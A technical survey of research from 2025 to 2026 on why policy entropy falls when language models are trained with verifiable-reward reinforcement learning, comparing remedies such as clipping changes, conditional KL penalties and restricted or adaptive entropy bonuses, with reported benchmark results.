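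Sinha and colleagues overstate this result when they describe it as inevitable collapse that doesn't depend on entropy regularisation. In the example, the odds grow ever more slowly because the advantages shrink as the wrong answer disappears. If all the answers earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero, so the exact updates would change nothing and only sampling noise could cause collapse. The equation also applies only to plain expected reward. A KL penalty or entropy bonus changes the objective and gives training a fixed target to move towards.

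Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the outcome's share of the sampled group. If 12 of 16 correct answers reach outcome A and 4 reach outcome B, each A gets 1/0.75, or 1.33, and each B gets 1/0.25, or 4, so the two outcomes contribute the same total reward. A minimum share prevents extreme rewards for rare outcomes. Ideally, the policy then produces each outcome in proportion to its reward, so rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0 lead to probabilities of 53%, 47% and 0%. This works well when bad outcomes get no reward, but if one outcome got 1 and a thousand others got 0.1 each, the best one would receive only about 1% of the probability.

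Unlike MARA, this method counts outcomes instead of individual texts. Sinha and colleagues tested it in a grid where 35 paths led to outcome A and 7 to outcome B, with equal rewards. GRPO with an entropy bonus found both outcomes early in training but later chose A nearly every time. With inverse probability scaling, GRPO reached both about equally often, although it used only a few of the paths to each. The method requires a program that can check whether two answers count as the same outcome, which is easy for a number or a graph but difficult for a story.

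The team also used HypoSpace, a set of tasks with a known list of valid solutions, and measured the share of that list each trained language model produced. All the methods compared had a KL penalty, including FlowRL, which tries to match a distribution based on the rewards.

| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16% | 13% | 44% |
| Three-dimensional structures | 32% | 27% | 90% |
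| Boolean programs | 10% | 11% | 61% |

These gains are large, but they depend on the settings. The 44% for causal graphs was the best of 15 combinations of group size and minimum share, and the others ranged from 18% to 42%. The molecule results are harder to interpret. On the stricter drug-discovery task, Sinha and colleagues' method found 1,478 molecules scoring above 0.80, while the baseline, REINVENT, found about one. In GX-Chen's experiments, REINVENT used twice as many evaluations and found more than 5,000 on a task with the same name. Its near-total failure in Sinha's experiments probably reflects a difference in the set-up.

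### Drift over long training

In 2026, Huang and colleagues offered another account, based on an ideal update that raises expected reward while limiting how far the whole distribution moves. This update multiplies the probabilities of all equally rewarded answers by the same factor, so it preserves the odds between them. Sinha's equation gives a different result because it follows the gradient with respect to the policy's scores, which can change the probabilities of equally rewarded answers by different factors.

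Actual updates also contain sampling noise. In RLVR, the model's own correct answers effectively serve as the target for the next update, so a random loss of variety at one step changes that target. SFT's examples stay fixed and can correct earlier errors. To show that the noise itself matters, Huang and colleagues gave every answer a reward of −1. Entropy still fell on average, even though common answers received the most penalties, which might be expected to increase it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, subtracting a baseline to reduce the noise also slowed the fall.

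Some loss of entropy is simply the result of higher accuracy. If ρ is the share of correct answers, the entropy over whole answers is

H = h(ρ) + ρ·H_correct + (1 − ρ)·H_wrong

where h(ρ) is the entropy of being right or wrong, at most 0.69. The team found that wrong answers usually had several times the entropy of correct ones. Suppose the two entropies are 60 and 20. As accuracy rises from 25% to 90%, total entropy falls from about 51 to 24, even if the correct answers remain as varied as before.

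An ordinary KL penalty also penalises this harmless change, which limits the reward. Huang and colleagues therefore proposed conditional KL, which penalises only changes in the distribution among correct answers. For each correct answer in a group, the algorithm computes log(π/π_ref) and subtracts the average over the group's correct answers. Wrong answers are exempt from the penalty. If two correct answers have log-ratios of 2 and 1, the centred values are 0.5 and −0.5, so the first receives a penalty and the second a bonus. If both have become more likely by the same factor, neither receives a penalty or a bonus.

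They tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics problems with GRPO. Conditional KL with a coefficient of 1 kept correct answers about as varied as ordinary KL with a coefficient of 0.3, and reached higher accuracy over 20 passes through the data. Training without a penalty gave the highest accuracy on problems similar to the training set, but performance collapsed on Apex 2025, a much harder set. Conditional KL did better than an ordinary penalty of similar strength across these tests.

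Conditional KL and MARA have different target distributions. If the reference model makes one correct answer 15 times as likely as another, conditional KL's target keeps that ratio, while MARA's makes the two answers equally likely. Conditional KL can therefore preserve the variety that remains when reinforcement learning begins, but it can't restore what SFT has already removed.

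## Falling entropy in reinforcement learning on checkable answers, 2025 to 2026

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) usually lowers a language model's policy entropy, often to almost zero early in training. Part of this fall is harmless because it comes from wrong answers becoming rarer. Researchers disagree about whether the rest stops the model from learning more or simply accompanies learning.

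### The early fall and a fitted law

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models from four open families, with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, on mathematics and programming problems. They used no KL penalty and sampled eight answers to each problem. They discarded problems on which all eight were right or all were wrong, since a group with equal rewards gives GRPO no training signal. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy over 2,400 updates came in the first 200, and more than 90% of each came in the first 800.

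Accuracy on test problems, R, closely followed the entropy H:

R = −a·exp(H) + b

The team fitted a and b separately for each model and type of problem. Under the law, accuracy rises linearly as exp(H), roughly the effective number of choices per token, falls. At zero entropy, exp(H) is 1 and accuracy reaches a ceiling of b − a. If a is 0.15 and b is 0.70, lowering entropy from 0.5 to 0.1 raises accuracy from 45% to 53%, but lowering it from 0.1 to zero adds less than two percentage points.

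The team used the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models to predict accuracy over the next 200 steps, with an average error of 0.9 points on mathematics and 1.2 on code. Three different reinforcement learning algorithms produced the same curve for Qwen2.5-7B. Within the Qwen2.5 family, a and b also changed smoothly with model size, so the team could use small models to predict the ceiling of a larger one.

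The law describes runs with no intervention to maintain entropy. In these runs, entropy falls while accuracy rises, and both level off at about the same time, so a good fit can't show that the loss of entropy caused the gain in accuracy. Cui and colleagues don't claim that the law is universal, and they note that other teams saw different patterns with other models or training data.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could improve without the usual loss of entropy. They used an adjustable entropy bonus to keep the model's entropy near its starting value of 0.37, and its average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 20.4% to 45.4%. Ordinary GRPO reached 45.0%, with a final entropy of 0.02.

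### Why entropy falls

Language models compute token probabilities from softmax scores known as logits. Differentiating the entropy with respect to one token's logit gives −p(log p + H), where p is the token's probability. If an update changes the logits by small amounts Δz, entropy therefore changes by about

ΔH ≈ −Σ p·(log p + H)·Δz = −Cov(log p, Δz)

The second form follows because −H is the average of log p. When already likely tokens get the largest logit increases, the covariance is positive and entropy falls.

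The next step is to work out how rewards change the logits. Suppose the policy has a separate logit for every token in every context, and training takes plain gradient steps with learning rate η. Each logit then changes by η·p·A, where A is the token's advantage, so

ΔH ≈ −η·Cov(log p, p·A)

The natural policy gradient adjusts each step for its effect on the whole distribution. With this method, the factor p disappears and the covariance is between log p and A. Cui and colleagues adapted this analysis from a 2025 article by Jiacai Liu.

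In this example, two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, giving an entropy of 0.33. The correct token earns a reward of 1 and the other earns 0. The table shows one update with η = 1.

| | Likely token is correct | Rare token is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Advantage of the likely token | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Advantage of the rare token | −0.9 | 0.9 |
| Change in the likely token's logit | +0.09 | −0.09 |
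| Change in the rare token's logit | −0.09 | +0.09 |
| Covariance | 0.036 | −0.036 |
| Entropy after the update | 0.29 | 0.36 |

Entropy falls if the likely token is correct. If the rare token is correct, entropy rises to a peak of 0.69, when the two tokens are equally likely, then falls as the correct one takes over. Successful training on this problem ends with low entropy in both cases.

In Cui's runs the covariance stayed positive throughout training, which explains the steady fall in entropy. It was larger on easy problems, where the model's preferred answers were usually right, and smaller on hard ones.

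Jin and colleagues trained one version of a model only on tokens with positive or zero advantages, and another only on tokens with negative or zero advantages. Final entropy was 0.015 in the first and 0.88 in the second. Reinforcing a sampled token takes probability from all the others, which tends to lower entropy because the sampler mostly draws tokens that are already likely. Penalising a likely token raises entropy by shifting probability to the others. The two versions were almost equally accurate on the mathematics tests, at 42.3% and 42.7%.

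### Two tests of the covariance formula

Cui and colleagues checked their formula on Qwen2.5-7B by treating each whole answer as a single action. The covariance and the fall in entropy followed similar curves during training. Jin and colleagues then measured both covariances, with and without the factor p, in five training runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The rank correlations between each covariance and the actual change in entropy from step to step were generally weak.

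Jin and colleagues suspect that the optimiser is the cause. The derivation assumes plain gradient steps, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, which scales each weight's update according to its recent gradients, so the logits no longer change in proportion to p·A. This remains a hypothesis, since their comparison did not include a run with plain gradient steps.

A later test supported the formula much more strongly. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 with six algorithms and compared successive checkpoints. The covariance correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall in 42 of 44 cases, and the median error in the size of the change was 12.7%.

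The two results are compatible because they test different parts of the argument. Yu and colleagues measured how the logits had changed and calculated the covariance over the whole vocabulary. Their prediction doesn't depend on the optimiser or the advantages, and by calculus it must work if the changes are small enough. Jin and colleagues started from the advantages, so their prediction also required the logits to change as they do in the simplified theory. They also compared single steps, where sampling noise matters more than between widely spaced checkpoints.

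Weight sharing may be another reason, besides AdamW, that the advantages predict so poorly. A real model shares its weights across tokens and contexts, so raising one token's logit also changes others. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) derived a more general formula in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* that includes the overlap between the gradients of different tokens. It reduces to a simple relation between advantage and log-probability only if that overlap is zero.

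The covariance formula therefore reliably describes how changes in logits affect entropy, but it is much less reliable for predicting the next change from a batch of rewards.

### How clipping limits rare tokens

PPO and GRPO save computation by making several updates with the same batch of answers. After the first update, the policy is no longer the one that wrote those answers. The algorithms therefore track a ratio for each token,

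r = π_new(token) / π_old(token)

where π_old is the policy that produced the batch. They then maximise the average of

min(r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

where clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. At the usual setting of ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by 20%. A token with a negative advantage stops once its probability has fallen by 20%.

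The upper limit affects rare tokens most. A token with a probability of 90% can never reach it, because a 20% increase would exceed 100%. A token at 1% reaches it at 1.2%. If each batch raised that token to the limit, it would need 22 batches to reach 50%, and the sampler would have to draw it in every batch. The lower limit has the opposite effect on variety, because it stops rare tokens in wrong answers from losing probability too quickly.

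Petrenko and colleagues proved that if every token stays within these limits, the entropy in any given context can't change by more than 20% per batch. Clipping doesn't strictly enforce the limits, because it removes a token's own gradient only after the ratio has passed one of them. A single update can therefore overshoot, and updates to other tokens can push the probability further.

Reusing a batch more often also speeds up the fall in entropy. In Jin's experiments, GRPO ended with an entropy of 0.12 with one update per batch, 0.023 with two and 0.018 with four. The extra updates raised average accuracy on mathematics from 44.1% to 45.0% but lowered average pass@64, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts, from 74.4% to 71.3%.

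### Clip-Higher, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, raises only the upper clipping limit, from 1.2 to 1.28, a change known as Clip-Higher. A rare token in a correct answer can then gain more probability before clipping stops it. It would need 16 batches instead of 22 to rise from 1% to 50%. Jin and colleagues compared this with other changes to the limits.

| Range allowed for r | Final entropy | Average accuracy on mathematics |
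|---|---|---|
| 0.80–1.20 (default) | 0.018 | 45.0% |
| 0.80–1.28 (Clip-Higher) | 0.54 | 44.0% |
| 0.72–1.20 | 0.016 | 43.9% |
| 0.88–1.20 | 0.047 | 42.2% |
| No limits | 0.067 | 45.0% |

Clip-Higher raised entropy above its starting value of 0.37, but accuracy did not improve. Entropy was higher without the clipping limits than with the default ones, so the default limits had lowered it on balance. Entropy still fell a long way without them, so clipping was not the main cause of the fall.

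Clip-Higher has no target for entropy, so the policy can also become too random. Petrenko and colleagues saw DAPO's entropy rise uncontrollably in some runs. Their remedy, ADAPO, adjusts how far the upper limit lies above 1, starting from DAPO's 0.28. It increases this margin by 5% when entropy is below its starting value and reduces it by 5% when entropy is above that value, keeping the limit between 1.2 and 1.32.

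Cui and colleagues instead targeted the individual tokens with the greatest effect on entropy, after finding that neither an entropy bonus nor an ordinary KL penalty improved accuracy. They gave each token a score:

(log p − average log p)·(A − average A)

The average score in the first step was 0.003, but the highest-scoring 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65. Clip-Cov randomly picks tokens with scores between 1 and 5, about 0.02% of the batch, and leaves them out of the update. KL-Cov selects the highest-scoring tokens (0.2% for the 7B model and 0.02% for the 32B model) and adds a penalty on them for moving away from the policy that wrote the answers. Unlike the penalty in RLHF, this one doesn't tie the model to a frozen reference.

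The arithmetic suggests that these methods mainly restrain improbable tokens in wrong answers, although the usual explanation is that they restrain likely tokens in correct ones. Suppose average entropy is 0.5, so the average log-probability is −0.5. Even a token with a probability of 1 exceeds that average by only 0.5. With eight answers per problem, GRPO's advantages can't exceed about 2.6, so the token's score can't be much above 1.3. A token in a wrong answer with a probability of 0.5% and an advantage of −1.2 scores about 5.8. The most extreme scores must therefore come mainly from tokens like this, unless average entropy is above 2.

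In a similar measurement, Yu and colleagues found that the top 1% of tokens accounted for 70% to 99% of the positive covariance in failed answers, compared with 5% to 18% in successful ones. For one algorithm, ties made the top group much larger than 1%. Likely tokens in correct answers have small scores, but there are so many of them that they could still cause much of the fall in entropy.

The table shows Cui's results for Qwen2.5-32B. AIME is an American mathematics competition, and each year's test has 30 problems.

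| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.8% | 16.2% | 84.2% | 45.2% |
| Clip-Higher | 35.6% | 22.3% | 77.2% | 46.5% |
| Clip-Cov | 32.3% | 22.7% | 87.0% | 50.6% |
| KL-Cov | 36.8% | 30.8% | 84.6% | 51.6% |

These averages are calculated from the individual test scores and differ from the published averages by up to 0.7 points. All three methods did much better than GRPO on AIME 2024, but KL-Cov's lead over Clip-Higher was less than half a problem. Its lead was clearer on AIME 2025 and across all seven tests. With Qwen2.5-7B, KL-Cov's average was only 2 points above GRPO's, compared with 6.4 points for the larger model. Cui and colleagues suggest that the larger model gained more because it had learned more in pretraining that exploration could bring out.

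Other teams have not consistently reproduced these gains. In Jin's experiments, KL-Cov averaged 43.5% on mathematics, while Clip-Cov and GRPO both averaged 45.0%. Dropping the same share of positive-advantage tokens at random gave 44.9%. Clip-Cov kept more entropy than this random version (0.21 versus 0.06), so covariance does identify tokens that matter for entropy, but the extra entropy did not improve accuracy.

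In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, Clip-Cov had the best average on the 3B model and KL-Cov on the 7B model, but they trained each model only once, and a single AIME problem changes a score by 3.3 points. In the 7B run with Clip-Cov, accuracy on MATH500 later fell from 60.8% to 0.2% between steps 3,600 and 4,000, as answers grew until they hit the length limit. Once nearly every answer fails, all the rewards in a group are equal, and GRPO has no signal with which to recover.

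A newer method weights advantages by their covariance instead of singling out a few tokens. The 2026 paper *Taming Extreme Tokens* reports that this method kept accuracy on MATH-500 between 86.2% and 87.0% at every checkpoint tested, while accuracy with ordinary GRPO fell from 85.0% to 79.8%. GRPO scored lowest when its entropy was high, so unstable entropy can accompany poor results even when the policy has not collapsed.

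### Collapse caused by rounding

In March 2026, Petrenko and colleagues found that numerical precision could determine whether entropy rose or fell. Many developers train in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that covers a wide range of values at low precision. Common training software rounds the model's outputs to this format before calculating r, the ratio used to decide when to clip.

Rounding errors in the log-probabilities make the ratio too high on average, because it depends on the exponential of their difference. If an error of 0.1 is equally likely to be positive or negative, the calculated ratio is either 1.105 or 0.905 times the true one, and the average of these is 1.005. Petrenko and colleagues confirmed that, with rounding, tokens reached the upper limit more often and the lower limit less often. Rare tokens in correct answers therefore gained less probability, and those in wrong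 answers could lose more, which is the opposite of Clip-Higher's effect.

The remedy was to calculate the ratio in full precision and train in float16, which also uses 16 bits but stores each value more precisely. The team tested it by training Qwen3-8B with DAPO on AppWorld, a benchmark in which a model completes tasks with software tools. Entropy had collapsed before the change but rose rapidly afterwards. Some of the collapses reported earlier may therefore have been caused by a software fault rather than by the algorithm.

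Clipping can't explain every case. When GRPO makes only one update per batch, the new and old policies are the same during the update, so no token reaches a clipping limit. Entropy in Jin's experiment still fell by about two thirds under this setting. The AppWorld comparison changed both the rounding of outputs and the number format for training, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Whether low entropy limits later learning

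If low entropy limits learning, a model with little entropy left should struggle with a new task. Petrenko and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-8B on AIME problems and then on AppWorld, and also in the opposite order. Averaged over three runs, models first trained with GRPO, which had lost most of their entropy, did poorly in the second stage, while models trained with DAPO or with a method that directly controlled entropy did better. These results fit Shen's proof that the gradient of a softmax policy can't exceed a fixed multiple of its entropy. However, the algorithms also differed in other ways that could have affected the results.

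The same team found that accuracy depended more on entropy throughout training than on its final value. Runs that lost entropy early ended with worse scores, while entropy differences that arose only in the last steps had little effect. This makes sense if randomness mainly helps the model find good answers. The relationship was stronger on AppWorld than on AIME. The team suggests that Qwen3's developers had already optimised it heavily for competition mathematics, leaving less to discover.

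For a single training task, entropy does not reliably predict accuracy. In Jin's comparison of training methods, the rank correlation between the two ranged from −0.89 on a programming benchmark to 0.63 on instruction following. GTPO, one of the algorithms Yu and colleagues tested, reduced entropy almost to zero within the first quarter of training. A 7B model trained with GTPO still solved 71.0% of MATH500 problems, compared with 71.8% for GRPO.

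Low entropy also makes a model's probabilities less useful for telling its right answers from its wrong ones, a problem that accuracy scores don't reveal. Jin and colleagues found that GRPO raised the probabilities the model assigned to both its correct and its incorrect answers, and narrowed the gap between them. Both effects were stronger when the team deliberately lowered entropy.

### Base models that overtake trained ones

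Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, argued that RLVR mostly makes a model quicker to find solutions it could already reach. The trained model solves more problems with one attempt at each, but the base model can overtake it as the number of attempts, k, grows, according to Yu and colleagues' summary of the finding.

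Suppose a trained model always solves 70% of a set of problems and never solves the rest, while its base model has a 5% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. The trained model leads by 70% to 5% with one attempt per problem, but the base model overtakes it at 24 attempts and solves 96% of the problems by 64. If real models behaved like this, training would have left the model unable to solve 30% of the problems it could sometimes solve before.

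Cui and colleagues accept that such a ceiling exists when entropy runs out, but attribute it to the loss of entropy rather than to reinforcement learning itself. A trained model that beats its base model even when both get many attempts would support their view, and Jin's results include several. The table gives pass@64 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after training on mathematics.

| Test | Base model | GRPO, one update per batch | GRPO, four updates per batch | Clip-Cov |
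|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 60.0% | 63.3% | 63.3% | 70.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 33.3% | 50.0% | 56.7% | 53.3% |
| MATH500 | 95.6% | 96.8% | 90.8% | 95.8% |
| AMC 2023 | 92.5% | 97.5% | 90.0% | 97.5% |
| Minerva Math | 60.3% | 64.3% | 55.5% | 62.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 30.1% | 33.5% | 34.6% | 34.6% |
| IFEval (instruction following) | 80.5% | 72.9% | 70.4% | 69.1% |

With one update per batch, GRPO beat the base model on all five mathematics tests and on programming, as did Clip-Cov. With four updates, GRPO fell behind the base model on three of the mathematics tests, which supports the view that aggressive training on each batch reduces coverage. Every trained model did worse on instruction following, which was not part of the training. RLVR therefore causes the loss that Yue and colleagues described, but only in some settings.

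Sixty-four attempts may be too few for the base model to overtake, so these results can't rule out a crossing at a larger k. But pass@k becomes a weaker measure of reasoning at very large k, because lucky guesses become more likely. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve about 6% of the problems in 64 attempts and 64% in 1,024. A base model that overtakes only after a thousand attempts may be guessing more widely rather than reasoning better.

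Yu and colleagues addressed part of this problem by checking the reasoning as well as the answer. They used a judge model, which they checked against human labels, to identify valid solutions and group them by strategy. The effective number of strategies fell in every model after training, by amounts ranging from almost nothing to 16%.

The models that kept more strategies generally had a higher pass@64 on MATH500. The GTPO models kept the fewest strategies at both sizes and had the lowest pass@64, at 85.6% for 3B and 89.6% for 7B, compared with 92.8% and 94.8% for the base models. Some trained 3B models slightly exceeded their base model, but the best trained 7B model only matched its base. Yu and colleagues describe the correlation as exploratory, since it is based on only six trained models at one size and five at the other.

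## Entropy bonuses applied to language models, 2025 to 2026

The classical entropy bonus works poorly in language models. With a small coefficient it usually changes accuracy by less than a percentage point, and with a slightly larger one it can turn the output into random tokens. Modified versions do better. They limit the bonus to plausible tokens or adjust its coefficient during training, and some apply it mainly to hard problems or important words. Some methods with no entropy bonus do almost as well. Nearly all the evidence comes from mathematics problems.

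### Between no effect and explosion

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with a plain entropy bonus and no KL penalty. With a coefficient of 0.005, entropy exploded at step 40. With a coefficient of 0.001, entropy fell early in training, much as it did without a bonus, and average accuracy on five mathematics tests was 44.5%, compared with 44.2% for the same algorithm with no bonus.

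To see what had gone wrong at 0.005, the team gave a problem from AIME 2024 to both the original model and the exploded one. For the first token, the original put most of the probability on a few sensible words, while the exploded model spread it almost evenly over the whole vocabulary. Entropy was high at only a few positions in the original's answer but at nearly every position in the exploded model's, which was mostly meaningless text.

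A bonus coefficient that suits one set of problems can harm another. In *Revisiting Entropy Regularization*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on easy school mathematics and, in separate runs, on competition problems. A stronger bonus raised accuracy on the competition problems but lowered it on the easy ones. At a coefficient of 0.1, accuracy dropped suddenly on both sets and the answers grew much longer.

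The plain bonus can still help. When Zhang and colleagues tuned a fixed coefficient for Qwen3-8B-Base, average accuracy on four mathematics tests rose from 46.0% to 48.8%. Shen found that the bonus also reduced the GPU time needed to reach ordinary GRPO's best score, from 57 hours to 49 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and from 237 to 215 for a second model of the same size. This fits the theoretical result that entropy can speed up learning.

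### Why the size of the vocabulary matters

An entropy bonus that works with few actions can fail with many. In the earlier simplified case, one action earns 1, all the others earn 0, and α is 0.1. The optimal policy gives the bad actions a combined 0.04% of the probability if there are 10 actions in total, and 87% if there are 150,000, roughly the vocabulary size of a Qwen model.

Researchers use much smaller coefficients for language models, but the reward at stake in a single token is often much smaller too. If a model solves a problem only 5% of the time, a token that ruins the answer lowers the expected reward by just 0.05. The optimum depends on this gap divided by α, so at α = 0.005 the bad tokens again get 87% of the probability. At α = 0.001 they get almost none. Bad tokens also lower the success rate, which shrinks the gap further and can make them even more likely. This calculation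 assumes that the reward and the bonus have equal weight at each token and that training reaches the optimum. It illustrates how a fivefold change in α could matter so much, but it can't be used to predict where a real model's entropy will explode.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning*, found that on average fewer than five of Qwen2.5-7B's 152,064 tokens had a probability above one in a million. They argue that the entropy bonus affects the remaining tokens most strongly, because its gradient contains the factor 1 + log p, which is largest in magnitude for the least likely tokens. But that is the gradient with respect to the probabilities, whereas training changes the logits. The gradient with respect to a token's logit is −p(log p + H), where H is the entropy, so the bonus has very little effect on the logit of a very unlikely token.

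The combined push on the tail can still become large. Suppose entropy is 0.5 and each of 150,000 tail tokens has a probability of one in a billion. Their slopes add up to 0.003, while a single alternative with a probability of 10% has a slope of 0.18. If the tail tokens together held 1% of the probability, their slopes would add up to 0.16. The tail therefore has little influence at first but gains more as its probability grows, which may be another reason why entropy stays under control at one coefficient and grows uncontrollably at another.

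Hu and colleagues tested the role of unlikely tokens by changing only which tokens counted towards the bonus. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 57.9% on AIME 2024 with no bonus, 53.2% with a bonus over the whole vocabulary and 58.1% with a bonus over the likely tokens alone. The harm seems to have come from the unlikely tokens, but the bonus had no clear benefit even without them. The 4.7-point loss equals about 1.4 of the test's 30 problems, and the team didn't repeat its training runs.

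A toy experiment by Shen supports the same explanation. With 100,000 actions, a plain entropy bonus improved learning when 10 or 15 of them were optimal, but not when only one or five were.

### Why the length of an answer matters

Small chances of error add up over a long answer. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being bad and one bad token spoils the whole answer, about 97% of 32-token answers are still good, compared with 60% at 512 tokens and 2% at 4,096. This calculation is also simplified, since a model can recover from some mistakes and many tokens do not affect the result.

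Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, looked for this effect by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct under different limits on answer length. One task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. A coefficient of 0.0001 improved accuracy when answers could have at most 32 tokens, but not when they could have 512. A coefficient of 0.01 lowered accuracy by 30 points at the shorter limit and by 64 points at the longer one, nearly all the accuracy the model had there without a bonus.

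On MATH, a set of competition problems, entropy bonuses started to hurt at a higher token limit. Coefficients of 0.001 and 0.0001 still helped with a limit of 512 tokens, but every coefficient hurt at 4,096 tokens and above. A length limit also changes what kind of reasoning the model can learn, so these results don't isolate the effect of accumulating errors.

Huang and colleagues conclude that a coherent chain of reasoning becomes statistically impossible at long lengths, but this overstates their own results for mild bonuses. With a coefficient of 0.001 and a limit of 8,192 tokens, the model scored 56.6% on MATH, compared with 57.0% without a bonus. Stray tokens in the test answers are unlikely to have caused this small loss. The test sampler used a top-p of 0.7, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together hold 70% of the probability, so it would never draw from a tail holding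 0.1%. The training sampler had no such cut-off, so any damage from the tail must have occurred mostly during training, when the model learned from answers that contained stray tokens.

### Limiting the bonus to plausible tokens

One remedy is to compute entropy over only part of the vocabulary. Shen's method, AEnt, drops the least likely tokens, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one, and rewards the entropy of the resulting distribution. It beat the plain bonus by an average of 1.6 points with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 1.9 points with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. But in these experiments it dropped only the bottom third or quarter of the vocabulary. In the example with 150,000 tokens, dropping a third would lower the bad tokens' share only from 87% to 82%, so the smaller vocabulary probably doesn't explain all of the gains.

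Huang and colleagues propose trust-region entropy (TRE), which keeps far fewer tokens. One version computes entropy over the two most likely tokens. The other uses the smallest set that holds 99% of the probability, so the bonus disappears wherever a single token holds that much. TRE also multiplies the bonus to compensate for the smaller set, by about 17 when the set has two tokens. Its coefficient of 0.001 therefore isn't comparable with the same coefficient in a plain bonus.

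With the 1.5-billion-weight model, the 99% version beat the plain bonus by 1.6 points on MATH and 3.8 on Countdown. Enlarging the set reduced the benefit. Raising the threshold from 99% to 99.9% lowered Countdown accuracy from 67.0% to 65.7%, and going from two tokens to ten lowered it from 66.3% to 65.0%. This gives some further support to the argument about the tail. Fixing the number of tokens also has a drawback, because often only one token is right. During training on Countdown, the two-token version lowered the average probability of the most likely token to about 0.67 for a time, while ordinary PPO kept it near 0.99.

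SIREN, a method from Jiang and colleagues, restricts the entropy bonus in two ways. It computes entropy only within a top-p set of tokens, and it applies the bonus only at the positions in each answer where that entropy is highest. These positions often hold words such as "Then" that determine where the reasoning goes next. Removing the first restriction lowered average accuracy from 46.1% to 43.1%, and removing the second lowered it to 44.0%.

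These restrictions alone did not prevent an entropy explosion. SIREN also steers entropy towards a target. Without this part, entropy rose too high even with a coefficient of 0.0001, and accuracy fell to 30.6%. This may be because the top-p set depends on the current policy. When the bonus evens out the probabilities inside the set, it lowers the most likely token's logit and raises the logits of the others in the set. This can increase the probability of tokens outside the set, and some of them then enter it.

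### Steering entropy towards a target

In 2018, soft actor-critic replaced a fixed coefficient with a target entropy, and several of the new methods use the same idea. The closest is adaptive entropy regularisation (AER), by Zhang and colleagues. After each update, AER raises a global coefficient by a fixed step if entropy is below the target and lowers it by the same step if entropy is above. Soft actor-critic adjusts its coefficient in the same way, except that its steps are proportional to the gap between entropy and the target.

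Soft actor-critic sets its entropy target by the number of dimensions in an action, which has no obvious equivalent for text. AER instead uses a fraction of the model's entropy at the start of training, because that starting value varies with the model, the data and the sampling temperature. The default fraction is 0.4, so a model that starts with an entropy of 0.5 has a target of 0.2. Accuracy peaked at this fraction and fell when the target was much higher or lower. Soft actor-critic also includes future entropy in an action's estimated value, whereas the bonuses for language models generally act directly on each token's distribution.

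AEnt targets an entropy range instead of a single value. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Shen raised the coefficient when entropy fell below 0.15 and lowered it when entropy rose above 0.24. Adjusting the coefficient didn't improve accuracy over keeping it constant, but it stopped entropy and answer length from growing out of control midway through training.

SIREN keeps its coefficient fixed and penalises the squared difference between the current entropy at the selected positions and its initial value there. If the initial value was 1.0, the penalty is 0.16 at an entropy of either 0.6 or 1.4, so it discourages both decreases and increases. Jiang and colleagues also tested this penalty without the restrictions on tokens and positions. Average accuracy with majority voting was 52.3%, compared with 49.2% for the plain bonus, but the accuracy of single answers was slightly lower, at 43.6% compared with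 44.5%.

### Choosing which problems and words get the bonus

AER gives a larger bonus to harder problems. If g is the share of sampled answers to a problem that are correct, the problem's coefficient is

α·max(0, ρ − g)/ρ

where α is the global coefficient and ρ is a cut-off, normally 0.2. A problem that the model never solves gets the full coefficient, one it solves 10% of the time gets half, and one it solves at least 20% of the time gets nothing.

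Zhang and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately on Qwen3-8B-Base. The tuned plain bonus averaged 48.8%. Adding only the difficulty rule gave 53.7%, adding only the target entropy gave 53.5%, and the full method reached 55.4%. The best cut-off they tried was zero, which averaged 55.8% and limits the bonus to problems where every sampled answer is wrong. The reward gives GRPO no training signal on these problems, but the bonus still changes the model.

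Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PAEC*, trace adaptive coefficients to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, and argue that researchers should also decide which positions in an answer get the entropy. Their method, position-aware entropy calibration, gives each position a score of

s₁ + 0.3·s₂

Here s₁ is the entropy of the top-p set divided by the maximum for a set of that size, and s₂ measures how close the two most likely tokens are in probability. If two tokens are equally likely, s₁ and s₂ are both 1 and the score is 1.3. If the odds are nine to one, s₁ is 0.47, s₂ is 0.2 and the score is 0.53. Positions with high scores get most of the bonus. In an example solution, these positions were often at words such as "Therefore" and "Since". A further penalty applies if entropy at these positions falls below a set fraction of its value early in training.

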